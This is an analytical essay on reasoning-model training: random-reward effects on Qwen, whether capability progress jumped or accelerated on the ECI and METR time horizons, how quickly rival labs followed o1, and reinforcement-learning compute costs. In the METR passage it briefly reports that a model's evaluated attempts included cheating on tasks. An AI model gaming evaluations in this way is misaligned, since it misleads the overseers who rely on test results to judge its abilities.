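Results from Qwen are also a poor guide to older models because Qwen can improve even when its rewards are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews an experiment in which training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on 500 MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2, another open model, improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards.

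Researchers disagree about the cause. Qwen may have memorised much of the test. Given 60 per cent of the text of each MATH problem, it reconstructed 54.6 per cent of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed 3.8 per cent. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that bad rewards lead the model to retrieve memorised answers. *Checking the Checkers* lists two other explanations. The clipping in the training formula may strengthen Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, or the gains may depend on how strong the model is before training.

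*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the problems it used for training had not leaked into Qwen's data, and that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's answers are. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of OLMo 2 responded differently to training on the same attempts with random rewards, which suggests that the effect depends on what a model has already learned.

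Under any of these explanations, an easy gain on Qwen2.5 is weak evidence that the same method would have worked on GPT-3.5 or PaLM. If random rewards produce most of the improvement, the experiment measures something about the model's earlier training that an older model may not share.

### The nearest thing to a test on an old model

Zeng and colleagues gave the same reinforcement learning to ten base models, including Mistral-7B-v0.1 from 2023. They used GRPO on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, rewarded only right answers, and chose the difficulty to suit the model. These are the results for five of the models, with AIME scores averaged over 32 attempts:

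| Base model | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 (2023) | 21.2 → 75.0 | 4.2 → 15.8 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B (early 2024) | 28.4 → 78.5 | 19.4 → 39.6 | 0.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (mid-2024) | 39.7 → 79.2 | 13.6 → 23.0 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (late 2024) | 88.2 → 91.7 | 64.6 → 78.2 | 0.3 → 15.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B (January 2025) | 78.6 → 92.0 | 43.6 → 70.6 | 0.5 → 13.1 |

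The 2023 model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose by more than 50 points in one short training run, to 75.0 per cent. The far larger PaLM achieved about the same score in 2022 by taking the most common answer from 40 attempts. Some of the gain probably came from cleaner formatting, but it would still have been impressive in 2023.

It did not become a reasoning model in the later sense. Its score on AIME stayed near zero, and it did not check its work or backtrack more often. Many of its answers ran to the length limit, and Zeng and colleagues found incoherent text in a mixture of languages in them. It rarely earned a reward on the hardest training problems, and the training broke down. The 2025 Mistral model, by contrast, went from almost no checking and backtracking to showing these habits in about half of its answers.

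Mistral-7B-v0.1 was small and much weaker than the best models of its time. Zeng and colleagues also used the same training settings for every model and did not first teach Mistral the habits that had helped Llama. Their result is therefore good evidence that a modest gain was available in 2023, but weak evidence about what GPT-4 could have done.

### An experiment that would settle more

A better test would use a large base model from the period. For outside researchers, LLaMA-65B, which Meta released to researchers in February 2023, is a reasonable choice. OpenAI could do better with the original GPT-4 base model. All training problems and worked examples should date from before 2023 or be written by people, so that they contain no text from later models. The test problems should be newer than the model, such as those from AIME 2024 and 2025.

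One copy of the old model would go straight into reinforcement learning, starting with easy problems. Another would first be trained on a few thousand human solutions that include mistakes and corrections. The researchers should run the same code on a base model from 2024, to make sure that any failure comes from the old model and not from a bug. They should also take the most common answer from many attempts by the untrained old model, using as many tokens as the trained one.

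R1-Zero's training run cost roughly $200,000. A run with as many tokens would cost nearly twice as much with LLaMA-65B, because DeepSeek's base model uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. A budget of $2 million would leave room for several failed runs. LLaMA's context window of 2,048 tokens is a harder constraint, because R1-Zero wrote far longer answers. The researchers could extend the window, but they should report results with and without the extension.

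If either old model went from almost nothing to 10 per cent or more on AIME, roughly GPT-4o's score, with longer answers and real corrections, there would be a strong case that the labs had neglected the method. If both improved only on easy problems while the 2024 model improved on hard ones too, the labs would have had good reason to wait. If voting among the untrained model's answers achieved most of the same gain, the improvement would have come mainly from inference compute.

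### How much earlier could the gains have come?

Without that experiment, any date is a guess, but the evidence supports different guesses for a modest reasoning model and for one like o1. A modest model would write perhaps a thousand tokens, catch some of its own mistakes and do clearly better than a chatbot at school mathematics, easier competition problems and short programs. It could plausibly have appeared between September 2022 and September 2023, one to two years before o1-preview. The best models of 2022 already solved enough school problems to learn from, and researchers had published methods for self-training and voting by that spring. The later date allows for a year or more of engineering and for the possibility that PaLM and GPT-3.5, like the small Mistral model, would have produced a lot of repetition and gibberish at first.

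A model like o1-preview needed more, because it had to sustain long chains of thought on problems that earlier models almost never solved. It seems plausible that one could have been released three to twelve months earlier, between September 2023 and June 2024. GPT-4 was probably the first base model with a good chance of supporting such a model, and OpenAI took ten or eleven months to get from convincing results to a release. A lab that got such results soon after training GPT-4 could have had a product by late 2023. However, DeepSeek's small models failed, Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked, and Lambert reports a threshold of about 2024. These are reasons to favor a gap closer to three months.

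A lab with a modest reasoning model in early 2023 would have had evidence that the method worked better with stronger models, and could have planned a much larger run for GPT-4. Missing the modest gain may have mattered mostly because it delayed the larger one.

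## Did progress jump or speed up?

The lasting effect of adopting reasoning training late depends on whether the training raised capabilities once (a level shift) or made them grow faster (a slope change). If it was a level shift, a developer that adopted it a year late was behind only for that year, and its later models were as good as they would have been without the delay. With a slope change, every later model lacked the extra progress the developer would have made in that year.

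To separate a jump from a speed-up, one can fit one straight line to the scores of the best non-reasoning models and another to those of the best reasoning models. The gap between the lines on the day the first reasoning model came out is the level shift, and the difference between their slopes is the slope change. Dividing either by the old slope, as Christiano did for Go programs, converts it into years of earlier progress. Unlike the compute-equivalent gain, this unit combines the effects of larger training budgets and better methods.

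### The index in years of progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even though few of them have taken all the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A program finds the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce all the known scores. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

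Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted the two lines to models that set a record for their kind. Ten non-reasoning models run from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and thirteen reasoning models run from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The non-reasoning line rises by 6 points a year and the reasoning line by 14. Each year of reasoning models therefore added 8 points beyond the old pace, and 8/6 is about 1.3 years of progress at the old rate. (With the unrounded slopes, about 6.4 and 14.2, it is 1.2 years.)

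On the same lines, the initial jump was about 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6. The gap then widened by about 8 points a year because the reasoning line was steeper, so it doubled in about seven months. By June 2026 the reasoning line was about 18 points above an extension of the old one, a lead of roughly three years at the old rate. The initial jump accounts for about a quarter of that lead.

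The size of the jump is quite uncertain. Two versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI released three months apart in 2023 differ by 4.3 points on the index, almost as much as the jump itself. A second estimate comes from comparing reasoning models with the nearest non-reasoning model from the same developer:

| Non-reasoning model | Reasoning model | Gain (ECI points) | Years at 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
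| GPT-4o (Aug 2024) | o1-preview (Sept 2024) | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 2025) | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct (July 2025) | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (July 2025) | 5.7 | 1.0 |

The DeepSeek and Qwen pairs are the cleanest comparisons, because the two models in each pair are the same size and came out only days or weeks apart. All four gains are close to a year of earlier progress. They are a little larger than the gap between the lines, partly because the non-reasoning line runs above the actual scores of mid-2024 models. The best score before o1-mini was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0, so the record rose by 6.6 points in a day. However, much of that rise came from longer answers, which cost more, and the index ignores price.

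### Eight curves tested on later models

A steeper second line does not prove that anything broke in 2024, because progress could have been speeding up smoothly all along. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, compared eight descriptions of the trend:

| Curve | Formula | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | a constant rate |
| Reasoning split | a separate line for each kind of model | a jump and a new rate with reasoning models |
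| Piecewise linear | a line with at most one break | a new rate from the best-fitting date |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | very gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | a rate that keeps multiplying |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | growth without limit by a fixed date |

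It fitted them to four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and a measure from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Steady doubling is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but would always look like acceleration in plain minutes. Epoch AI built the mathematics index from results on single questions in MATH, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and the MathArena contests.

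A curve with more parameters can always fit known points more closely, so Epoch AI tested the curves on AI models left out of the fit. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured how well the curve predicted later ones, then added one more model and repeated this. For the ECI, the earliest fit used data up to June 2024. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the prediction error over the six months after each fit's cutoff. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, one of which drew a straight line between successive records so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. It then dropped single models or short stretches of data to see whether that changed which curve did best.

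Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index clearly sped up relative to a single straight-line trend from 2023 onward. Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit the three measures best overall. They showed a one-off jump and a slope roughly two to three times steeper for reasoning models.

The evidence for acceleration is stronger than the evidence for a break. On each measure taken alone, several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, and Epoch AI declined to name a precise growth rate. The split also had an advantage over most of the other curves, which need only a date. To use the split, a forecaster has to know which future models will be reasoning models, and nobody outside the labs could have known that in June 2024.

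WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that labs have not targeted such conditions in their recent reinforcement learning, which would fit the view that reasoning training helps mostly where developers apply it. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a real change in trend could have gone undetected.

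The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and where the labs were trying hardest. Epoch AI warns that other work may not have sped up as much. It also points out that the term "reasoning model" covers more inference compute, heavier reinforcement learning, and models that write out their reasoning, all of which arrived within a few months of each other. The split measures their combined effect. This limits what it can show about slack, because a neglected training method and greater spending on each answer would produce the same trend line.

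### A break five months too early

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, using data to December 2025, fitted two connected lines to the 17 models that had set a record on the ECI since December 2021, without sorting them by kind. The best-fitting date for the bend between the lines was 8 April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview. The 90 per cent interval ran from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, which was also before the release. Ho and colleagues, working with similar data, also found a bend in April 2024.

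If reasoning models caused the speed-up, it should not have started before they existed. Part of the discrepancy arises because the fit forces the lines before and after the bend to meet. Suppose progress jumped by 4.7 points in September 2024 and then rose 7.8 points a year faster than before. Extended backwards, the steeper line would cross the older one about seven months earlier (4.7/7.8 of a year), in February 2024. A fit that allows no jump will therefore tend to put the bend months before the real change.

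This does not explain everything, because progress in non-reasoning models also sped up. Claude 3 Opus, released in February 2024, scored only 0.3 points higher on the index than GPT-4 had almost a year earlier. By the release of GPT-4.5 twelve months later, the best non-reasoning score had risen 11 points. The non-reasoning average of 6 points a year therefore combines a nearly flat year with one that was not much slower than the reasoning models' 14 points a year.

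There are several possible reasons for this. Anthropic and Google had caught up with OpenAI, so three companies were now setting records. Developers may have used reinforcement learning on code before they sold anything called a reasoning model, as some observers suspected of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By early 2025 they could also train chat models on text written by reasoning models. In the last two cases, some gains counted under the old method would really come from the new one, so the split would understate the change.

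The flat year may also be partly a measurement error. If the March 2023 version of GPT-4 should have scored 121.9 points, as the June version did, then non-reasoning models advanced by about 8 points a year up to GPT-4.5. Reasoning models would then have added about 6 extra points a year, equal to roughly three-quarters of a year of earlier progress instead of 1.3 years.

Epoch AI's published rates differ for related reasons. Its earlier analysis found 8.3 points a year before the bend and 15.5 after it, while the later one found 6 and 14. The earlier analysis included models from before 2023, and the record rose by about 7 points between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and GPT-4 a year later. The later analysis starts at GPT-4, so it leaves out that rise. The earlier analysis also divided models by date, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other non-reasoning models of late 2024 in the fast period. Its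 two trend lines had to meet, so the jump made the second line steeper. Epoch AI also recalculates the whole index when new scores arrive, but this moves most models by less than a point. By the earlier figures, each year after the bend brought about 0.85 extra years of progress. Both analyses show a speed-up, but its size depends on choices that the data do not settle.

The precise dates make the speed-up look more certain than it is. In the earlier analysis, two trend lines scored better than one in 90 per cent of resampled datasets on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, and in about 80 per cent on a stricter one. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method still reported a speed-up 38 per cent of the time on average. They recommend treating a reported speed-up as a reason to look for other evidence.

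### METR's time horizons

METR's measure uses different tests, and the timing of its speed-up seems to fit reasoning models better. Epoch AI estimated that progress on this measure became 40 per cent faster from October 2024. But scores did not jump much when o1-preview came out in September. In the figures Epoch AI compiled, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 19 minutes in June 2024, about twice GPT-4o's 9 minutes. Then o1-preview reached 22 minutes, and an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still without reasoning training, reached 30 in October. The full o1 reached 39 minutes in December.

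DeepSeek's two models show the same pattern. V3's horizon was 18 minutes and R1's was 27, a gain of about half a doubling. That is three and a half months of progress at METR's long-run rate, while the gap between the same two models on the ECI is equivalent to thirteen months. The intervals around both horizons are wide, but a smaller jump on METR's tasks would make sense, because they mostly involve working with software over many steps and early reasoning training concentrated on problems with a single checkable answer.

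The change in slope is easier to see. In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its estimates with a larger set of tasks. Horizons had doubled every 196 days on average since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These figures understate the contrast because the longer periods include the recent fast growth. Part of the change, however, came from the new tasks. With the old ones, the doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days. The revision made the trend steeper because it cut the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent.

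In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days that year, down from 185 in 2024 and 210 before that, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Greenblatt had thought that much larger reinforcement learning runs might bring very fast progress, but concluded that they had produced no very large jumps.

METR's time-horizon scale may have exaggerated the growth in 2024. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) measured how hard METR's tasks are for AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed this range between GPT-4 and the end of 2024, so even a steady rise in ability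 would have looked like an acceleration.

METR's revised time horizons rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, doubling every 113 days. Irregularity in the scale can't explain this growth, because the scale is close to regular above 30 minutes. Uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks does not seem to explain it either. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for this uncertainty changed doubling times by less than 10 per cent, though the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of more than two. The time horizons therefore support a speed-up that lasted through 2025 better than a jump in September 2024.

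### S-curves placed end to end

A slope change might still be temporary. Many technologies follow an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all. A field can keep up its pace for decades by moving from one technology to the next. The airspeed record rose through several such curves as jets replaced propellers. If reasoning training follows the same pattern, its steep slope will last only until developers use up a backlog of gains. Progress would then return to the old rate, or stop if the older methods have also run out.

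Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, made this case with METR's data in February 2026. They fitted a single S-curve to 15 record-setting models and found that its midpoint, where growth begins to slow, had already passed on 6 June 2025. They also proposed a model with two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

In Ge and colleagues' model, base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve over time, and the reasoning part counts only for reasoning models. The two parts are multiplied, so reasoning training is worth more on a stronger base. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying becomes adding, and each new S-curve appears as a temporary rise on top of the others. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, slows as one component after another levels off, and flattens after the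 last. In their fit, the base curve passed its midpoint in November 2024 and the reasoning curve would reach its own in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levels off.

They acknowledged the weaknesses. They judged every curve on the same data they had fitted it to, and their two-part model has more parameters than METR's straight line. Their single S-curve had by far the smallest error when measured in minutes, but METR had fitted its line to logarithms, which gives less weight to the largest scores. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it does not fit S-curves because the early half of one looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

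Later scores have refuted the single S-curve. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the midpoint. The best models around the midpoint, in spring and summer 2025, had horizons of roughly 90 to 110 minutes, so the ceiling should have been a little over three hours. METR's December 2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, was almost five hours. Two weeks after the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Even the bottom of that interval is well above the ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranked the forecast first in its list of misidentified S-curves.

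The two-part model is harder to test, because high scores before July 2026 fit it about as well as they fit METR's exponential. By then METR could hardly measure the best models, since it calls time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In June METR (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if attempts to cheat count as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Both a trend that had levelled off and one that was still doubling could produce a result in that range.

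The ECI is further from its ceiling. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, scored 162.5, and no model released after it had beaten that score by mid-August. The fitted line had risen to 164.5 by then, so the top score was less than two months behind the trend. The earlier pause between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was longer, and progress was faster after it.

Evidence from the autumn counts against a plateau. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' AI research abilities were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. That month METR also published a study of Anthropic, for which the company gave it unusual access. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the study found that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of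 March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the increase probably came from AI systems doing AI research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes.

The public index also sped up, but by less. Its record rose about 13 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, then about 18 points a year until Claude Fable 5. The reasoning line's 14 points a year may therefore be an average of a slower and a faster period, and something other than reasoning training may explain part of the faster one.

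So overall progress did not level off when Ge and colleagues proposed it would. Their narrower idea, that gains from reasoning training would run down, could still be right, because a new source of progress can hide the fact that an old one is running out. The conference version has a much less cautious title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but Ge and colleagues said that further breakthroughs would keep exponential growth going and that they did not mean to offer a rigorous forecast.

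### What blurs a step

The choice of benchmarks can create or hide a jump. Ho and colleagues say that the tests behind the index probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, which would enlarge a jump caused by reasoning training. An index built from fiction writing, geography and WeirdML might have shown hardly any jump. Ho and colleagues' method also gives each benchmark a single average score, so splitting one test into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

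Models missing from METR's data make some gains appear later than they happened. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable systems, and in May 2026 it still had no estimates for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. When an unmeasured model would have set a record, its gain is counted as part of the next listed model's gain, so two moderate advances look like a single large one.

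Release dates have the opposite effect when a lab releases a single advance in stages. OpenAI published scores for o1 in September 2024, but customers got only o1-preview and o1-mini until December. On the ECI, o1 scored 142.7. Dating that score to the announcement would make the jump 10 points, or about 20 months of progress at the earlier rate, instead of nine months, and would make the slope afterwards gentler. Twenty months is probably too high, because the version OpenAI released in December may have been better than the one it tested in September. OpenAI had made the advance internally even earlier, as the results that convinced Noam Brown date from October or November 2023. If the company had released a model then, the break would have fallen before the spring of 2024, when progress in non-reasoning models began to speed up.

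## How fast did the labs use the gains?

OpenAI released o1-preview ten or eleven months after getting the results that convinced its researchers. Its rivals moved faster once they had seen the model. DeepSeek had a comparable one online in ten weeks, and by the end of March 2025 Alibaba, Moonshot, Anthropic and Google had released reasoning models.

### The sequence of releases

DeepSeek (2024) released R1-Lite-Preview on 20 November and reported that it matched o1-preview on AIME and MATH. It also published a chart, much like OpenAI's, showing that accuracy rose with the length of the model's reasoning. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, anyone could send the preview 50 messages a day for free and, unlike with o1, watch it reason. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview a week later. Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, described it as clearly inspired by o1.

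The full R1 came out on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot posted its report on Kimi k1.5 two days later.

| Date | Model | Developer | Time since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | – |
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 69 days |
| 27 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 76 days |
| December 2024 | o1 (full version) | OpenAI | 3 months |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
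| 22 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | 132 days |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 5 months |
| 5 March 2025 | QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 174 days |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 6 months |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 7 months |
| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 258 days |

How long it took to match o1 depends on the test. In *Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI gave o1 a score of 74.4 per cent on AIME, and *Kimi k1.5* reports 77.5. DeepSeek compared R1 with a later version of o1, labelled 17 December, only 34 days before R1's release:

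| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 (17 December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics (%) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond, science (%) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs (%) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot, code editing (%) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA, factual recall (%) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

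DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so it took the o1 scores from OpenAI's reports, and the test conditions may differ. Still, R1 had clearly caught up in contest mathematics and programming. It was furthest behind on SimpleQA, which mostly tests knowledge from pretraining, and V3 was weak there too. DeepSeek had reproduced the effect of reasoning training faster than it could close the gap in general knowledge.

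Anthropic and Google had far more money than DeepSeek but released their models later. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to beat o1's record on the ECI. But release dates don't show when a lab first got the method to work, and OpenAI's delay was longer than any of these.

### What secrecy protected

OpenAI's secrecy about o1's chains of thought and training method may have delayed rivals, but not for long. DeepSeek, for example, tried tree search and step-by-step scoring before settling on a simpler method.

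The training runs took little of that time. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero and R1 together trained for less than 12 days. DeepSeek first tried the method on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older chips, and scaled up when the results looked promising. It had already published GRPO seven months before o1-preview, and by December it had a strong base model. A lab without these would have needed much longer.

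Sixty-nine days is short for a project started from nothing, so DeepSeek probably had related work under way. But three Chinese companies released reasoning models in the four and a half months after OpenAI's announcement, and none had done so before it. Better base models alone would not explain that timing very well, because DeepSeek later got the method to work on a small Alibaba model from August 2024. Every rival learned from the announcement that reasoning training works at scale. A research manager who had put the chance of success at 5 per cent could now put it near 100 without running a trial.

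Another possible explanation is that DeepSeek trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers thought so, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). DeepSeek could not simply have copied o1's reasoning, because users saw only summaries of it. Ordinary chatbot answers in the pretraining data could have helped, but every company that trained on the web after 2022 had some of those.

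Reasoning models became much easier to copy after January 2025, when DeepSeek (2025) released R1's parameters under a licence that let anyone train other models on its outputs. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with OpenAI's $60 for o1-preview. Alibaba said 44 days after R1's release that its QwQ-32B performed comparably (Willison, 2025, *QwQ-32B*). QwQ-32B has 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's total, though R1 uses only 37 billion for each token. A researcher told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired, in some way, almost all of that year's reinforcement learning on language models.

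It is less clear how much the leading American labs learned from R1. The forum post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* shared an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, and one reader wondered whether R1-Zero had already been obvious to the big labs or Amodei was deliberately playing it down.

### What the first gains cost

Early in 2025 Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 operations and cost about $1 million. He assumed that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens during training. The estimated compute is about 20 per cent of the 3 × 10^24 operations used to pretrain V3, a figure discussed in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*.

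DeepSeek later published its own figures, which were much lower:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Under the published settings, R1-Zero would have used about 211 billion tokens if all 5.3 million attempts had run to their length limit. That maximum is roughly a tenth of what Erdil assumed. At six operations per active parameter per token, a common rule of thumb, it comes to at most 4.7 × 10^22 operations, or 1.6 per cent of V3's pretraining. The share of chip time was higher, because chips work less efficiently when generating text. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put it at 3.75 per cent in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*.

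Some later reasoning models used even less compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took under 0.01 per cent of the compute used in pretraining. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, the share was under 1 per cent. Both models were first trained on examples written by other companies' reasoning models, so these figures exclude the compute used to develop reasoning in those earlier models.

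OpenAI has disclosed o3's training compute only relative to o1's. A chart in its launch presentation showed o3 with ten times as much, but did not specify the kind of training. Epoch AI concluded that the chart almost certainly covered reinforcement learning alone, because the earliest version of o1 on it had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25 per cent on AIME. A model with so little training in total would be very unlikely to score that well. If o1's reinforcement learning cost about as much as R1's, o3's cost roughly $3 million, though the real figure may well be higher because o1 is probably larger than R1.

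These figures exclude failed experiments, staff and chip purchases. According to BGR, Amodei estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1 billion on hardware and that its total spending as a company was not vastly different from an American lab's. So R1 was cheap to train for a company that already had V3 and a large computing cluster.

### Amodei's "crossover point"

In an essay published in late January 2025, days after R1 came out, Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He said companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. For the moment, he wrote, they were at a "crossover point", where a powerful new method was at the cheap end of its scaling curve.

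Amodei's reasoning follows from the logarithmic curves OpenAI had published. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, then going from $0.1 million to $1 million improves a model as much as going from $100 million to $1 billion. The first step costs $0.9 million, which dozens of companies can afford, but the second costs $900 million, which very few can. While budgets are small, a company with a good base model can therefore catch up with much richer rivals. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes his prediction that this "will rapidly cease to be true" as everyone moves up the curve.

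Amodei was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and his case was stronger if R1's success had been cheap and would be hard to repeat. He was right that it was cheap, and if anything he overstated the cost. But such success did not become hard to repeat as quickly as he suggested. In May, DeepSeek's updated R1 approached the performance of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1*. That was about six weeks after o3's release, although more than five months after OpenAI first previewed it.

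Labs' budgets still differed widely. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that in a single year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Labs with less compute can partly make up for it by using it more efficiently. They can also train on the outputs of richer labs' models, a possibility that Amodei's argument about the price of each further step leaves out.

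### Epoch AI's forecast

If the gains were fast because budgets were small, they should slow once budgets became large. In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated when that might happen. OpenAI had increased the compute it used for reasoning training tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out about four months apart. The total compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Reasoning training is part of that total, so it could not keep growing faster than the total for long.

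Suppose reasoning training is g orders of magnitude smaller than the largest training runs and grows tenfold every m months. Fourfold growth is about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, so the gap closes after

g / (12/m − 0.6) years

If compute for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year (m = 4) and compute for reasoning training grows a thousandfold, the gap between them shrinks by 2.4 orders of magnitude a year. The largest runs at the time exceeded 10^26 operations. If the leading labs' reasoning training was near Epoch AI's figure for R1, the gap (g) was about 2.2 orders of magnitude and would close in about 11 months, in the spring of 2026. Reasoning training would then grow only fourfold a year. On a logarithmic curve, that would cut the yearly gain from extra reinforcement learning compute to a fifth of its previous size.

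DeepSeek's published figures would change the date. With a starting point of 4.7 × 10^22 operations, g is about 3.3 and the gap takes nearly 17 months to close. But o3 had already used ten times as much compute as o1, so the leading labs were probably further along than DeepSeek.

At least one company seems to have reached that point much sooner than forecast. Khatri and colleagues report that xAI, Elon Musk's company, raised its reinforcement learning compute between Grok 3 and Grok 4 by about as much as OpenAI had between o1 and o3. According to outside readings of xAI's figures, Grok 4's reinforcement learning used about as much compute as its pretraining. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, two months after the forecast was made. Another tenfold increase would have made xAI's total training run several times larger.

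That is one company's budget, but capability trends can test another part of the forecast. Epoch AI thought that progress in reasoning models might slow once the budgets converged. It had not slowed by June 2026, since the best score on the ECI rose faster after October 2025 than in the year before. Either most labs took longer to reach the limit, or something other than compute drove the later progress. Epoch AI had allowed for the second possibility, noting that better data and algorithms might account for most of the progress so far. Another possible explanation is that AI systems were speeding up research, as METR later found at Anthropic.

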